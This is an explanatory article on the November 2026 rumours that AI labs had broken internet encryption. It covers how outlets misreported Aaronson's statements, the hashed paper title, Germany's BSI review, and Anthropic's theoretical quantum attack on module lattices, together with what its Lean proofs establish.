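The Guardian brought the story to a general audience on Saturday 28 November, the day after the mock phone call. Aaronson told the newspaper that there were "well-attested rumours" about AI models and decades-old problems tied to encryption, according to Semblen's *NSA urges faster post-quantum encryption upgrade*, which compares how outlets covered the affair. America 2.0's *RSA Encryption* (2026) lists the headline as "AI labs sitting on 'bombshell' revelations that could cause global chaos, experts warn",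 while Recht quotes a version that ends in "experts believe".

The word "bombshell" came from Aaronson, but "global chaos" appears in none of his posts. By the time the Guardian published, he had said that the only result he had specific information about posed no imminent danger. He knew only rumours of the results that could have caused chaos. The headline combined the two, presenting the consequences of the rumoured results with the confidence that applied only to the first. It also attributed the claim to "experts", whereas Recht complained that the newspaper had "parroted" one expert, Aaronson.

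The Guardian's article was more careful than its headline. America 2.0 quotes the article's statement that "no concrete announcements have come from AI companies" about encryption. This is true and important, but it would not have reassured many readers, because a company keeping a breakthrough secret wouldn't announce it. Aaronson's statement the day before would have reassured them more, since he had said that a result was coming and that it would not endanger anyone yet.

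The phrase "well-attested rumours" can mean either that many people have repeated a rumour or that there is good evidence for it. Two days later, Aaronson wrote that he could not trace the "chain of custody" of the more alarming stories. So in the second sense, "well-attested" describes the coming theoretical result and not the rumours that RSA was broken, but a newspaper reader had no way to know this.

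Nature had covered the rumours on the 26th, two days before the Guardian, under the headline "Has AI just cracked Internet encryption? Rumoured 'bombshell' stuns scientists". The headline is dramatic, but it is phrased as a question and includes the word "rumoured". America 2.0 notes that Nature said it could not confirm the rumours and explained that a polynomial-time method can still be far too slow to use. Nature's article could not have included what Aaronson wrote on the 27th.

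Axios had no such excuse, because its article appeared more than 17 hours after the mock phone call. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, quoted Aaronson's "virtually certain" and his "bombshells". They left out that he was much less confident about what the bombshells were, and did not mention Friday's post. The headline on the page was the fairly sober "AI's assault on the impossible", but links on social media showed a different title, which added that the secrets were "too dangerous to publish".

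That phrase came from the reporters' own speculation that the companies or the US government might want to suppress a codebreaking breakthrough. The idea was already popular on social media, where, according to BigGo Finance, people wondered whether such a breakthrough was why OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back new models. A more ordinary explanation was that new safety requirements could slow releases, as an OpenAI spokesperson had said.

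The Axios article was better on the mathematics. Basu and Sabin quoted Nicky Mouha, a former NIST cryptographer, who pointed out that a proof of P = NP would not necessarily break cryptography in practice. They added that AI had not publicly broken any widely used modern encryption. But most of their article was about the danger of a proof that P = NP, whereas Aaronson had written on the 25th that he felt a proof that P ≠ NP was near. They quoted this in the last lines.

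MIT Technology Review published an explainer on Monday 30 November. According to Newsroom America, it described how Aaronson's statement had "coalesced" into a rumour about factoring, and said it was too early to assess the threat. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026), published the same day, cites a cryptographer who called a forthcoming Anthropic paper "very significant" but no threat to RSA. Aaronson had drawn essentially the same distinction on Friday. Both summaries, however, date the start of the story to Aaronson's post, which came ten days after the first post on Thorn's list.

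The New York Post made the strongest claims. Judging by its web address, the paper's 30 November story said that AI could soon "lock-pick much of the internet" and that some people feared it was already happening. Aaronson had never suggested that anyone was using an attack. Under his post that day, a reader asked him how it felt to be on the newspaper's online front page "even if somewhat misquoted".

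Other coverage was falsely reassuring. EconoTimes announced in a headline on the 27th that Aaronson "rejects" the rumours of a practical way to factor large numbers. In fact, he wrote the same day that he was "forced to take such rumors seriously", although he had no specific information about them.

The Defiant, a website that covers cryptocurrency, reported the story accurately under time pressure. It published *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) about three hours after Aaronson's post of 25 November. The headline includes both the qualification and the word "unverified", and in the summary beneath it, The Defiant reported that it had found no public confirmation of a fast factoring method at either lab.

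### Whether he should have spoken

A Financial Times newsletter called Aaronson's post of 25 November "very annoying". He first wrote that the newspaper had called him annoying, but changed the wording after a reader pointed out that it meant the post. Aaronson says that hundreds of people on social media called him an irresponsible rumour-monger, a bullshitter or worse. One critic, an investor in the quantum-computing company D-Wave, demanded that Aaronson's university fire him.

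The most detailed criticism came from Ben Recht on 1 December. He accused AI companies, cryptocurrency promoters and theoretical computer scientists of acting irresponsibly, and described Aaronson as a quantum-computing blogger turned "AI doomsday preacher". In his account, Aaronson's sentence about bombshells started a whisper campaign. On Friday someone posted that a lab had cracked RSA-2048, on Saturday the Guardian repeated Aaronson's claims, and on Sunday Musk endorsed the RSA rumour. On Monday the bombshell turned out to be pure theory that could not run on any existing machine.

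Aaronson did not start the rumours. BigGo Finance quotes Andrew Curran, who follows the AI companies closely, as saying that the talk was about ten days old when Aaronson's post appeared. Later in the same essay, Recht also blames Anthropic's presentation at MIT in the middle of the month for starting them.

He has a stronger case if his charge is that Aaronson made the rumours much more prominent. Until 25 November, newspapers had little to quote except posts by people who gave no source, but then they could quote a respected professor who was "virtually certain". Within three days, Nature, the Guardian and Axios had all run stories that used the word "bombshell".

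A critic could also object that the public could not act on the post, because it did not identify a vulnerable system to replace. Readers learned from an expert that something alarming existed but had to guess what it was, and many guessed RSA because people were already talking about it. Aaronson had foreseen this kind of problem, since he worried in the post about claims changing as people repeated them.

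His defence was that he had "refused to lie" when commenters asked him directly. In 21 years of blogging, he wrote, he had always tried to answer every question as openly and honestly as he could. He could have declined to comment, but because he usually answered everything, regular readers would have taken a sudden refusal as a yes.

This defence is stronger for the comments than for the post of the 25th. Comments mostly reach people already following the discussion, but Aaronson chose to repeat the answer in a main post, under four capitalised exclamations. These referred to mathematics, but a newcomer could easily connect them with the bombshells. He could have left out the cryptography paragraph or waited until he knew more, which took only two days.

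Aaronson's post of Friday the 27th is easier to defend, and it is the best argument for his having spoken at all. By then the rumours were spreading with or without him. The post about ring-LWE had left open whether Anthropic had a theorem or a working tool, and Aaronson answered that three days before Anthropic published. If the reporters who quoted him that weekend had used Friday's post instead of Wednesday's statement, their readers would have had a fairly accurate idea of what Anthropic was about to publish.

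Aaronson did not understand why Anthropic hadn't simply released the paper once the rumours were circulating. Recht agreed with him on this point and thought there had been "absolutely no need" to hold it back.

### How his statements held up

The prediction of 27 November was almost entirely right. Three days later, Anthropic published a theoretical attack, which needs a quantum computer that doesn't exist. Aaronson had written that "the labs" would release the breakthrough, but only Anthropic did. Opinions differed on whether it was "major", as he had promised. Recht called it a "total nothing result", while the cryptographer cited by Newsroom America thought it very significant.

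On the 30th, shortly before the release, Aaronson explained why he expected no imminent danger. The attack required a quantum computer and would be impractically slow even on one, and the encryption methods it targeted were apparently used only in hybrids with older ones.

His claim of 25 November, that the labs were sitting on at least one bombshell, also proved right. Anthropic's lattice paper confirmed it for one lab. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said they had each found further weaknesses, this time in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. If they had found these by 25 November, he was right about both labs. Curran had guessed that both labs had made discoveries, reasoning that their recent results were so similar that if one had an algorithm, the other probably had it too.

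This claim was fairly safe, though, given Anthropic's codebreaking results since July. It was also broad: a theorem about lattices, a better attack on AES or a practical break of RSA would each have confirmed it. Aaronson added to the public record the word of several trusted people that at least one of the unpublished results was a big one.

His prediction that new algorithms "will break currently deployed cryptosystems" is still unresolved. The December announcement makes it more likely. However, the labs did not say they could break any system in practice, and they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

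The same announcement does not fit neatly into the distinction he had drawn on the 27th between a theoretical result that endangered nobody and rumoured breaks that would be dangerous at once. The labs said they had found real weaknesses in cryptography that people use, but not an immediate threat. He was therefore right neither to dismiss the rumours of something worse nor to vouch for them.

A careful reader could have told the firm claims in Aaronson's posts from the doubtful ones without knowing any cryptography. On 25 November he was sure that a result existed but unsure what it was. On 27 November he was sure that one result was coming and that it was harmless for now, and he said that everything else was rumour. On 28 November, America 2.0 quoted the confident and doubtful parts of both posts side by side.

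But Aaronson made the two hard to separate. On the 25th, the confident sentence came right after an unqualified prediction about deployed systems. On the 27th, he put his most important statement inside a comic dialogue, in one long speech to a caller who then misunderstood it. Readers who saw only the Axios article could not separate the two, because it included "virtually certain" but not the sentence that followed.

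## Indirect signs on the last weekend and the headlines about ML-KEM

As the Guardian reported on Saturday 28 November, no AI company had yet announced anything about encryption. By Monday night Anthropic had published its papers. In between, people could judge the rumours only from indirect signs, such as an unexplained link and a government agency's statement that it was looking into the matter. Many people took these signs to mean that RSA had been broken. An announcement was coming, but none of the signs gave a good reason to think it would be about a break of RSA.

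### A link to an unpublished statement

Early on Sunday, Steve Weis, the Anthropic engineer who had factored RSA-896 in September, posted a link on X with no explanation. It led to a page on the website of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 cryptographers. The page was for a statement that, as Tangermann noted, "has not been published yet". The group intended to review advances in codebreaking and advise on how to disclose a break, according to Free Press Journal's *Has AI Cracked Banking & Bitcoin Encryption?* (2026).

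People understandably read this as a warning, since Weis worked for one of the two companies at the centre of the rumours and the word "incident" suggests that something has already gone wrong. Some cryptocurrency traders applied the news to Bitcoin, and analysts pointed out that about 35% of bitcoins are held at older addresses whose public keys anyone can see. That figure matters only if someone breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, and the link did not indicate which cryptographic method, if any, was vulnerable.

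About eight hours later, according to the timestamps encoded in X's post IDs, Weis tried to calm people down. "I'm just posting the link to the new group of cryptographers," he wrote, adding that its members were volunteers and that it was independent and not an Anthropic initiative. He thought the world would need more groups like it. Musk's reply about RSA-2048 came just over an hour after this clarification and reached far more people.

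The link was a sign that there was probably a new codebreaking result, because well-known cryptographers had put their names to a group for assessing such results and had a first statement on the way. This fitted Aaronson's prediction on Friday that a theoretical breakthrough was about to come out. But the group's existence didn't imply an emergency, since a panel of reviewers would be just as useful for a surprising theorem. If its members had known that someone could read the world's bank traffic, they probably wouldn't have started telling people with an empty web page.

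Weis's clarification that the statement was "not an Anthropic initiative" didn't rule out a connection with Anthropic either, since CIRG was assessing the company's results as a group of outside experts. It would have been wrong to conclude that the statement had nothing to do with Anthropic, and just as wrong to take the link for an announcement.

Free Press Journal handled most of this well, telling readers that the launch showed researchers were preparing for possible breaks but did not prove that one had happened. However, it also suggested that the breakthrough Aaronson had predicted could in theory affect RSA, although he had not said which method the result concerned. After a week of rumours about factoring, people had come to assume RSA when they didn't know the method.

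### The hashed title

On Sunday evening, American time, Charles Hoskinson, the founder of the cryptocurrency Cardano, posted a cryptographic hash of the title of Anthropic's paper. The hash didn't reveal the title, but it would let him prove later that he had known it. According to Aaronson, Hoskinson was one of many cryptographers who had been briefed on the result.

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a text of any length into a 256-bit fingerprint. The same text always produces the same fingerprint, and changing a single letter produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the fingerprint, or to find a second text that produces the same one. So a person can post the fingerprint today and reveal the text next week, and anyone can then hash the text and check that it matches.

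This hides the text only if nobody can guess it. Suppose an attacker can test a billion texts a second, which a good graphics card can do. If the text is a random string of 128 bits, there are 2¹²⁸ possibilities, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and testing them all would take about 10²² years. If the text is instead the title of a paper about attacking lattices, made up of five phrases with sixteen plausible choices for each, there are 16⁵ possibilities, or about a million, and the attacker can test them all in about a thousandth of a second. Even a trillion titles would take less than 17 minutes.

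The difficult part is writing a list that contains the exact title, down to the hyphens and capital letters. Michael DeBono did this with the help of two AI models, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Fable, and posted the title a little over ten hours after Hoskinson's post. Aaronson found this extremely amusing and said the method was basically to guess every plausible title. He also wrote that DeBono had used the models to "decrypt" the title, which a nervous reader could easily have taken to mean that another cipher had been broken. The hash function had worked as designed, but the title was too easy to guess.

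Hoskinson could have prevented this by adding 128 random bits (32 extra characters) to the end of the title before hashing it, and keeping them private until he revealed the title. An attacker with the correct title on the list would still have had to try it with each of the 2¹²⁸ possible endings, and Hoskinson could have proved just as much.

DeBono's match was the only sign that weekend that members of the public could check for themselves, by hashing the title and comparing the result with Hoskinson's post. A wrong title has a negligible chance of matching a 256-bit hash, so the match proved that Hoskinson had hashed this title on Sunday. Readers still had to take Hoskinson's word that a paper with this title existed and that its theorem was correct.

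The title itself is dense, but each part of it has a definite meaning:

| Words in the title | What they mean |
|---|---|
| Quasi-polynomial | The number of steps grows at a rate between polynomial and exponential |
| Quantum algorithms | The methods need a quantum computer |
| Integral lattices | Grids where multiplying the matching coordinates of any two points and adding up the results always gives a whole number |
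| Module lattices of small rank | Grids built from a few algebraic blocks, the family behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA |
| Power-of-two cyclotomic rings | The rule for shifting rows and changing signs within a block, for block lengths such as ML-KEM's 256 |

Anyone who understood these terms had most of the answer by about midday on Monday, London time. The attack needed a quantum computer, so it endangered nobody yet. It targeted lattices, not factoring or elliptic curves. The title left open how small "small rank" was, and therefore whether the attack covered the two to four blocks on each side of ML-KEM's table. It also gave no indication of the constants.

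Aaronson explained the title to a wider audience at 18:17 UTC. He wrote that if the result was correct, the structured versions of learning with errors could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers, and some of the main kinds of post-quantum cryptography were "not really 'post-quantum' at all". He expected the field to fall back on unstructured lattices, which need larger keys. When NIST chose its designs in 2022, he had asked people why they would "dance on the ledge" to save space, and he never got an answer that fully made sense to him.

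He had also heard that the constants made the attack impractical, but warned that constants "very often are improved". A careful reader could conclude that the result mattered for choosing future encryption but was no reason to stop using a bank's website.

### The BSI's review

More than two hours after DeBono had posted the title, news broke that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) was looking into a different claim. The agency said on Monday that it was reviewing claims that RSA-2048 had been broken. The Straits Times' *German cybersecurity agency examines claim RSA-2048 encryption was cracked* (2026) carries the agency's statement to Reuters. The BSI said that it was watching the debate closely, that its cryptography experts were "reviewing the matter intensively", and that it would give no further assessment until they had finished. The same report adds that no lab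 had publicly claimed such a break and that cybersecurity experts doubted it.

The BSI had started its review because of the rumours, so the review was not a new source, though it looked like a weighty one because it came from a government. EconoTimes' *Germany's BSI Assesses Musk Claim That RSA-2048 May Be Breakable* (2026) reports that the agency opened the review after Musk's statement, while the BSI mentioned only the public debate. Either way, anyone who treated Musk's remark and the German review as two pieces of evidence was counting the same rumour twice.

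The BSI would also have made the same statement whether RSA-2048 was broken or the whole story was nonsense. An agency that advises a government on encryption has to look into a claim this serious, and it will say that it is looking until it finishes. The alarming word "intensively" described how hard the experts were working, not what they had found. Nobody had published an algorithm or a factor for them to examine, and the BSI did not suggest that it had received anything in private.

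Readers on Monday should have inferred that the BSI, a competent agency, thought the claim worth checking and had not confirmed it. That was reassuring about the BSI but gave no information about whether RSA was broken. *BSI Reviews Unproven RSA-2048 Cracking Claim* (Paganini, 2026) made this clear in its headline that evening and reported that no public evidence showed a break.

Tangermann reported the review under a headline that the BSI was warning RSA may have been cracked, then added that the agency had recently raised its assessment of the threat to IT systems to "tense to critical". That assessment covered IT security in general. Hackers had attacked hundreds of websites that month, including those of major banks, so Germany had plenty of reasons for concern unrelated to factoring. But mentioning the assessment straight after the review made it sound as if the agency already knew something.

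### Reports from people who knew the subject

Better information arrived on Monday afternoon. Reuters' *Anthropic plans announcement around 'the security of post-quantum encryption', sources say* (2026) cited three people familiar with the matter, who asked for anonymity because they were not authorised to discuss it. They expected an announcement shortly, possibly that day. Hindustan Times published a copy of the story, *Anthropic prepares post-quantum encryption announcement amid cybersecurity concerns, sources say* (2026), at 16:07 UTC.

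These sources were anonymous, as Musk's had been, but their claim was much easier to test because they named a company, a subject and a date. Readers would know within a day or so whether it was right. The reporters also knew who their sources were and could ask them how they knew. Musk's readers had no such assurance about the "few people" he had heard from.

The words "post-quantum" should have changed the discussion, because post-quantum methods are the replacements for RSA. A weakness in them would be bad for plans to move away from RSA, but it wouldn't weaken RSA itself. Reuters explained that such a flaw might have no immediate consequences but could still disrupt preparations for quantum computers. The sources said that much would depend on whether the flaw was merely theoretical or easy to exploit, which Reuters could not find out. Three US government bodies, including NIST, did not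 immediately respond to its questions. A few hours without an answer on the Monday after Thanksgiving means very little, though some readers may have found it ominous.

Reuters had now reported, on the same day, that Germany was investigating RSA and that Anthropic was about to announce something about encryption. In the article with the "Apocalyptic" headline, Tangermann described both and wrote that it was unclear whether they were related, "but the timing is certainly striking". The reports coincided because weeks of talk about a real but different result had produced the rumours about RSA, or at least kept them going, and the rumours had led to the German review.

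*Anthropic Preparing Announcement About Its Encryption Discovery* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Wired suggested the announcement had nothing to do with RSA and that documents already in circulation pointed to lattices. Wired also raised the possibility that Anthropic would set out a plan for moving to new kinds of encryption, which would have been milder news than the attack it actually published. Tangermann now told readers that it was not the time to panic and that the company might be warning of "a distant and entirely theoretical threat". Both of his articles carry the same date, so anyone who shared the earlier one that morning was spreading a view he had largely dropped by the evening.

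The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi went further than the anonymous sources, writing on X on Monday that he had obtained a copy of the result, that it was "very significant" and that it did not concern RSA. Shaw (2026), in *Anthropic Encryption*, quotes him as adding that the result "seems to have been entirely discovered by prompting Claude" and that he had no idea where scientific research was heading.

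This was stronger evidence than Aaronson's prediction of 27 November, because Aaronson had not read the paper. A reader could conclude that a finished document existed and that a specialist had read it and been impressed. The "seems" in Kobeissi's last remark matters, though, because a finished paper may not reveal how much help people gave the AI. "Very significant" was a judgement about research, but a reader who had spent the weekend worrying about a bank account would probably not take it that way.

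At 20:10 UTC Brumfiel (2026), in *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, answered the question that Reuters had left open. Three independent researchers had confirmed to NPR, the US public radio network, that Anthropic had found a theoretical attack on lattice-based encryption. One called it a surprise "as a theoretical matter". The experts saw no immediate risk to the public and thought that the attack might never be usable. Anthropic had still not published anything, but the public could now read an accurate account of the result in a single news story.

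### How "theoretical" dropped out of the headlines

Most of the alarming headlines about ML-KEM that evening go back to a second Guardian story, published by 20:31 UTC under the headline "Anthropic to announce it has cracked advanced data protection encryption". Other outlets' later versions of the story agree that the encryption was ML-KEM, that the attack was an algorithm for a quantum computer, and that it was therefore unlikely to cause immediate trouble. That was broadly right. But the Guardian's headline used "cracked" where NPR's used "a theoretical way to crack", and several of the outlets that rewrote the Guardian story kept the stronger word or replaced it with "break".

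The earliest of these was Newpost.gr's *Guardian* (2026), a Greek story whose headline begins with the name of its source. It said that Anthropic had reportedly "broken" ML-KEM with a quantum computer. The writer had confused an algorithm designed for a quantum computer with one that somebody had run on a quantum computer. This greatly exaggerated the news, because a quantum computer large enough to break ML-KEM could very probably run Shor's algorithm too, which would put RSA and elliptic curves in immediate danger. Yet the story also said that nothing would change for readers in the short term.

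Sixteen minutes later the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti published *Anthropic сообщит о новом способе обхода современного шифрования, пишут СМИ* (2026), which also credits the Guardian. The headline translates as "Anthropic will report a new way of getting around modern encryption, according to the media". It is very vague, but it makes no false claim about a quantum computer. The summary says only that the research may call into question the strength of one modern encryption method.

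Basis Desk's *Anthropic Algorithm Breaks ML-KEM Encryption* (2026), which had appeared by 21:36 UTC, had no hedging in its headline. It ran on a cryptocurrency news site that uses AI to write its articles, and was labelled "AI-generated, source-verified". Its only listed source was the Guardian. According to the summary at the top, the finding "invalidates a key post-quantum standard" and would force cloud providers, messaging apps and security agencies to look for alternatives. Further down, the article called the weakness theoretical and explained that the attack needs quantum hardware. The site says it checks each article against its sources by machine. Such a check can catch an invented quotation, but with a single source it can't show that the source's own headline was too strong.

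Shaw, writing for the website El-Balad, followed at 23:25 UTC with a headline about an "ML-KEM break" that would raise the costs of quantum security. Shaw was more careful in the text, calling the finding a warning shot, but wrote that Anthropic had named Signal, Amazon and the National Security Agency as users of ML-KEM. Basis Desk took the same three names from the Guardian, so the list was more likely the newspaper's than Anthropic's. Readers could have concluded that Anthropic had named three organisations as being at risk.

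Shaw also quoted Aaronson as saying that if an ordinary computer could run an algorithm that breaks RSA, AI would almost certainly be what discovered it. Aaronson was predicting what would find such an algorithm if one exists, but readers could easily miss that condition in a story about a break that had supposedly just happened.

These headlines should have called the attack "theoretical", because the important doubt was whether anyone could ever use it. Adding "reportedly" would not have been enough, since that word expresses doubt about whether something happened, and by Monday evening there was little doubt that Anthropic had found an attack. A reader who saw "Anthropic reportedly breaks ML-KEM" and later learned that the report was true would conclude that ML-KEM was broken.

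The headlines were defensible in the loose sense in which specialists use "broken", but wrong in the practical sense. Nobody who had been unable to decrypt an ML-KEM message on Sunday could do so on Monday night. Browsers mostly used ML-KEM in combination with a second key-exchange method, so even a practical break of ML-KEM would not by itself have exposed their traffic.

After Anthropic published, the missing word "theoretical" reappeared in ABC News' *Anthropic says it found a theoretical way to crack encryption* (2026), which was online by 00:41 UTC on Tuesday. Less than an hour later, Otto (2026) reported in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that, according to the company, the work weakened the mathematics behind two standards only slightly and posed no real-world risk to today's security. But both were new stories from other outlets, and someone who had seen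 only "Breaks ML-KEM" had no particular reason to look for them.

### A delay with another explanation

Several of these stories also mentioned that Anthropic was delaying its next AI model. Basis Desk said in a single sentence that the company had discovered a way to break ML-KEM "while delaying next-generation model training to January". Further down, a box for investors listed the six-week delay as the headline risk, directly above a line about the compromised standard.

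People on social media had already been wondering whether the labs were holding back models because they could break codes, and this arrangement seemed to support that suspicion. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said instead that the company wanted to improve its safety tests, the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its makers intend) and the protection of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). He added that the delay was not a response to a breach. Basis Desk's summary mentioned the safety reasons, but his remark about a breach appeared only in the body of the article.

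Anthropic could have had a reason for the delay other than the one it gave. But by Basis Desk's account, it had moved the start of the model's main training from November to January, so the delayed model could not have found an attack that Anthropic had reportedly presented at MIT on 17 November. In Shaw's version, early training was already under way when Amodei announced the pause, but that hardly makes the model more likely to have found the attack. The attack had come from models that already existed, and they could still have produced it if the next one was delayed.

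## The four papers Anthropic published on 30 November

Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography within about three hours of NPR's report on Monday, after two weeks of claims about what a lab might have found. Anyone can read the theorems in the "lattices" folder of formal-math, the company's public repository on the code-sharing site GitHub.

Anthropic wrote on the GitHub page that the results "were discovered by an internal research Claude model" (News Wire, *Anthropic AI finds theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption*, 2026). The company has not released this model. AI models also wrote formal versions of the proofs in Lean so that a computer could check them. *Anthropic's Claude Found a Theoretical Crack in Post-Quantum Encryption* (Faisal, 2026) puts the number of main theorems checked this way at 132. The word "discovered" leaves open how much people guided the model,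 for instance by choosing the problem. The amount of guidance matters for judging Claude's abilities but doesn't affect whether the theorems are true.

### Which problems the main theorem covers

The first paper contains the attack. It proves that a quantum computer could solve certain module-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), these include some versions of ring and module learning with errors. ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on the module form.

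The attack exploits the symmetry that keeps the keys of these schemes small. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, a guide for the security company Trail of Bits, explains that the most practical earlier attacks essentially ignore this symmetry and treat a structured lattice as a generic one of the same size. Anthropic proved that a quantum computer could do better, provided the blocks making up the lattice are extremely large.

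Anthropic told CIRG that it had found no better way to attack any mainstream lattice scheme, structured or unstructured, with an ordinary computer. It had also found no better quantum attack on the unstructured schemes. The paper therefore doesn't help an attacker who lacks a large quantum computer.

CIRG distinguishes the theorem from other recent work, in which researchers used OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis to obtain slightly subexponential attacks on structured lattices. The running time of these attacks grows a little more slowly than an exponential. In theory, this is a much smaller improvement than a quasi-polynomial method, but the attacks don't need a quantum computer. A reader who saw both results in November could easily have combined them into the false claim that an ordinary computer could now break ML-KEM in quasi-polynomial time.

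Ryan adds a third scheme, FN-DSA, to the two in the headlines. FN-DSA is a signature scheme that NIST also selected. It uses lattices of the same general family, but its security depends on a different problem, called NTRU. Ryan thinks that the result breaks none of the three schemes, but that cryptographers should reassess their strength in light of it.

### How a faster method can be slower

CIRG gives the attack's running time as n^(poly(k) log n), leaving out some smaller factors. Here n is the length of each block in the scheme's table (256 in ML-KEM), k is the number of blocks on each side, and poly(k) is some polynomial in k, such as k² or k³. If k stays fixed while n grows, the formula becomes n^(O(log n)). O means "up to a constant multiple", which can make an enormous difference in an exponent. With logarithms to base 2 and n = 256, a multiple of 1 gives 256⁸, or 2⁶⁴ steps, which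 a very well-funded attacker with ordinary computers could manage. A multiple of 10 gives 2⁶⁴⁰ steps, which nobody will ever manage. Theorists write both as n^(O(log n)), so nobody can tell from the formula alone whether an attack is usable.

The constants also determine how large a problem must be before a new method becomes faster than an old one. The table compares two invented methods, which are not estimates for ML-KEM or for Anthropic's attack. The old method needs 2^(n/4) steps, which is exponential, and the new one needs 2^((log₂ n)³), which is quasi-polynomial. Each entry is the exponent, so 128 means 2¹²⁸ steps.

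| n | New method: (log₂ n)³ | Old method: n/4 | Fewer steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 512 | 64 | Old |
| 512 | 729 | 128 | Old |
| 1,024 | 1,000 | 256 | Old |
| 8,192 | 2,197 | 2,048 | Old |
| 16,384 | 2,744 | 4,096 | New |
| 65,536 | 4,096 | 16,384 | New |

At n = 512, the old method takes 2¹²⁸ steps, which is already too many to run, and the new one takes 2⁶⁰¹ times as many. The new method becomes faster only at about n = 9,100. At n = 16,384 it is faster by a factor of 2¹³⁵², but it still needs 2²⁷⁴⁴ steps. At every size where the new method is faster, it takes too many steps to run. It is still a big improvement in theory, because its lead grows without limit as n increases.

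Anthropic's attack is in a similar position. Otto reports that, at the sizes in use, it is far slower than previously known attacks, which are themselves far too slow to matter. The standards use block lengths of 256, 512 or 1,024, and Ryan describes the lengths at which the new attack would be faster as "extremely large".

The standards also don't grow in the direction that helps the attack. CIRG points out that the speed-up appears as n increases, whereas ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach higher security levels by increasing k and leaving n at 256. Another toy calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that poly(k) is k³ and that the hidden constant is 1, so that the number of steps is 2 to the power k³ × (log₂ n)². With two blocks of 256 on each side, the exponent is 8 × 64 = 512. There are two ways to double the number of unknowns from 512 to 1,024:

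- Doubling the length of each block to 512 raises the exponent to 8 × 81 = 648.
- Doubling the number of blocks on each side to four raises it to 64 × 64 = 4,096.

The difficulty of an attack that ignores the structure depends mainly on the total number of unknowns, so doubling either the block length or the number of blocks would roughly double the exponent. In the toy example, then, adding blocks is a very good defence against the new attack, but lengthening them is a poor one. The real polynomial may differ from k³, but the formula has the same general shape. It gives a quasi-polynomial running time only when the blocks get longer, and ML-KEM's block length is fixed.

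FN-DSA is at a disadvantage here because it reaches its higher security level by doubling n from 512 to 1,024. Designs based on the ring form of learning with errors have a single block, so they too can grow only by lengthening it. The formula suggests that if anyone makes the attack practical, it would be harder to restore security with larger keys in such designs than in ML-KEM.

### What a Lean check establishes

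In July, Anthropic's model recovered HAWK signing keys, which showed that its attack worked. Nobody can demonstrate the lattice attack in this way, so the proof is the only evidence that the method works, and a mistake in a long proof can go unnoticed.

Lattice cryptography had a scare of this kind in April 2024. The cryptographer Yilei Chen posted a paper with a quantum algorithm that would have estimated, in polynomial time, the shortest distance between two points of any lattice. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of about n^4.5 in n dimensions, whereas the error of earlier polynomial-time methods could grow exponentially. Aaronson (2024), in *That IACR preprint*, wrote a week later that this would be "an extremely big deal" if correct, although it would not quite break the main lattice schemes. For eight days, specialists could not tell whether the foundations of post-quantum cryptography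 were sound. Then Chen announced that two researchers had independently found an error, which he did not know how to fix.

A Lean check is meant to catch such errors before anyone else has to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, a proof written for people skips many obvious steps, while Lean requires every one. It accepts a step only if the step follows by fixed rules from definitions and earlier results. If a step fails, the program reports an error, and the theorem remains unproved until someone repairs the gap.

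The computer checks that a proof establishes its formal statement, but it can't check that the statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example with Fermat's Last Theorem. A programmer might state the theorem as: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. This is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include 0, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would still accept it as a meaningful statement, but would reject any attempted proof.

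A formal statement that is true but weaker than the published theorem is harder to notice, because its proof will still pass Lean's check. In October, OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its mathematical results. The Xena post estimates that for about 38 of them, or one in eight, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. In some of these cases, the code covers only an intermediate result.

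Someone also has to run the check. When Anthropic asked the Xena blogger to examine its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the blogger's computer ran out of memory. The blogger declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The computer scientist Richard DeMillo, who co-wrote a well-known critique of formal verification in 1979, was similarly cautious about the lattice papers. In Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), he warns that formal correctness does not make the Lean theorems equivalent to every claim in the papers, and he supports this by linking to a file named "departures" in Anthropic's repository. Anyone relying on one of the 132 theorems should therefore read its formal statement as well as the paper. The main theorem had a further safeguard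 because several members of CIRG had received the drafts two weeks earlier. In their assessment, they state which lattices the attack covers and how its running time grows.

The main result is therefore much better supported than Chen's was in its first week. But DeMillo also warned that a method which improves as problems grow may be no use for breaking real encryption, and no proof checker can help with that. Lean could verify that the invented quasi-polynomial method in the table eventually beats the exponential one, even though the method would be useless in practice.

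### The other three papers

CIRG writes that the remaining three papers strengthen the theoretical foundation for cryptography based on unstructured lattices, the slower alternative with larger keys. Otto also reports that they strengthened confidence in this alternative.

Lattice cryptography rests largely on theorems called reductions. A reduction shows that anyone who could solve one problem could use the solution to solve another. In 2005, Oded Regev proved the most important reduction for plain learning with errors. He showed that anyone who could solve randomly chosen instances could also, with a quantum computer, find approximate answers to certain problems about every lattice, including the hardest ones. So if quantum computers can't solve those problems for the hardest lattices, random instances of learning with errors must be hard for them too.

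The theorem therefore shows that if the worst cases are hard, random keys are hard to break too, and nobody has a comparable theorem for factoring. But the conversion from one problem to the other is inefficient, so Regev's theorem guarantees little about the exact key sizes in use. It also leaves open whether the worst cases are hard.

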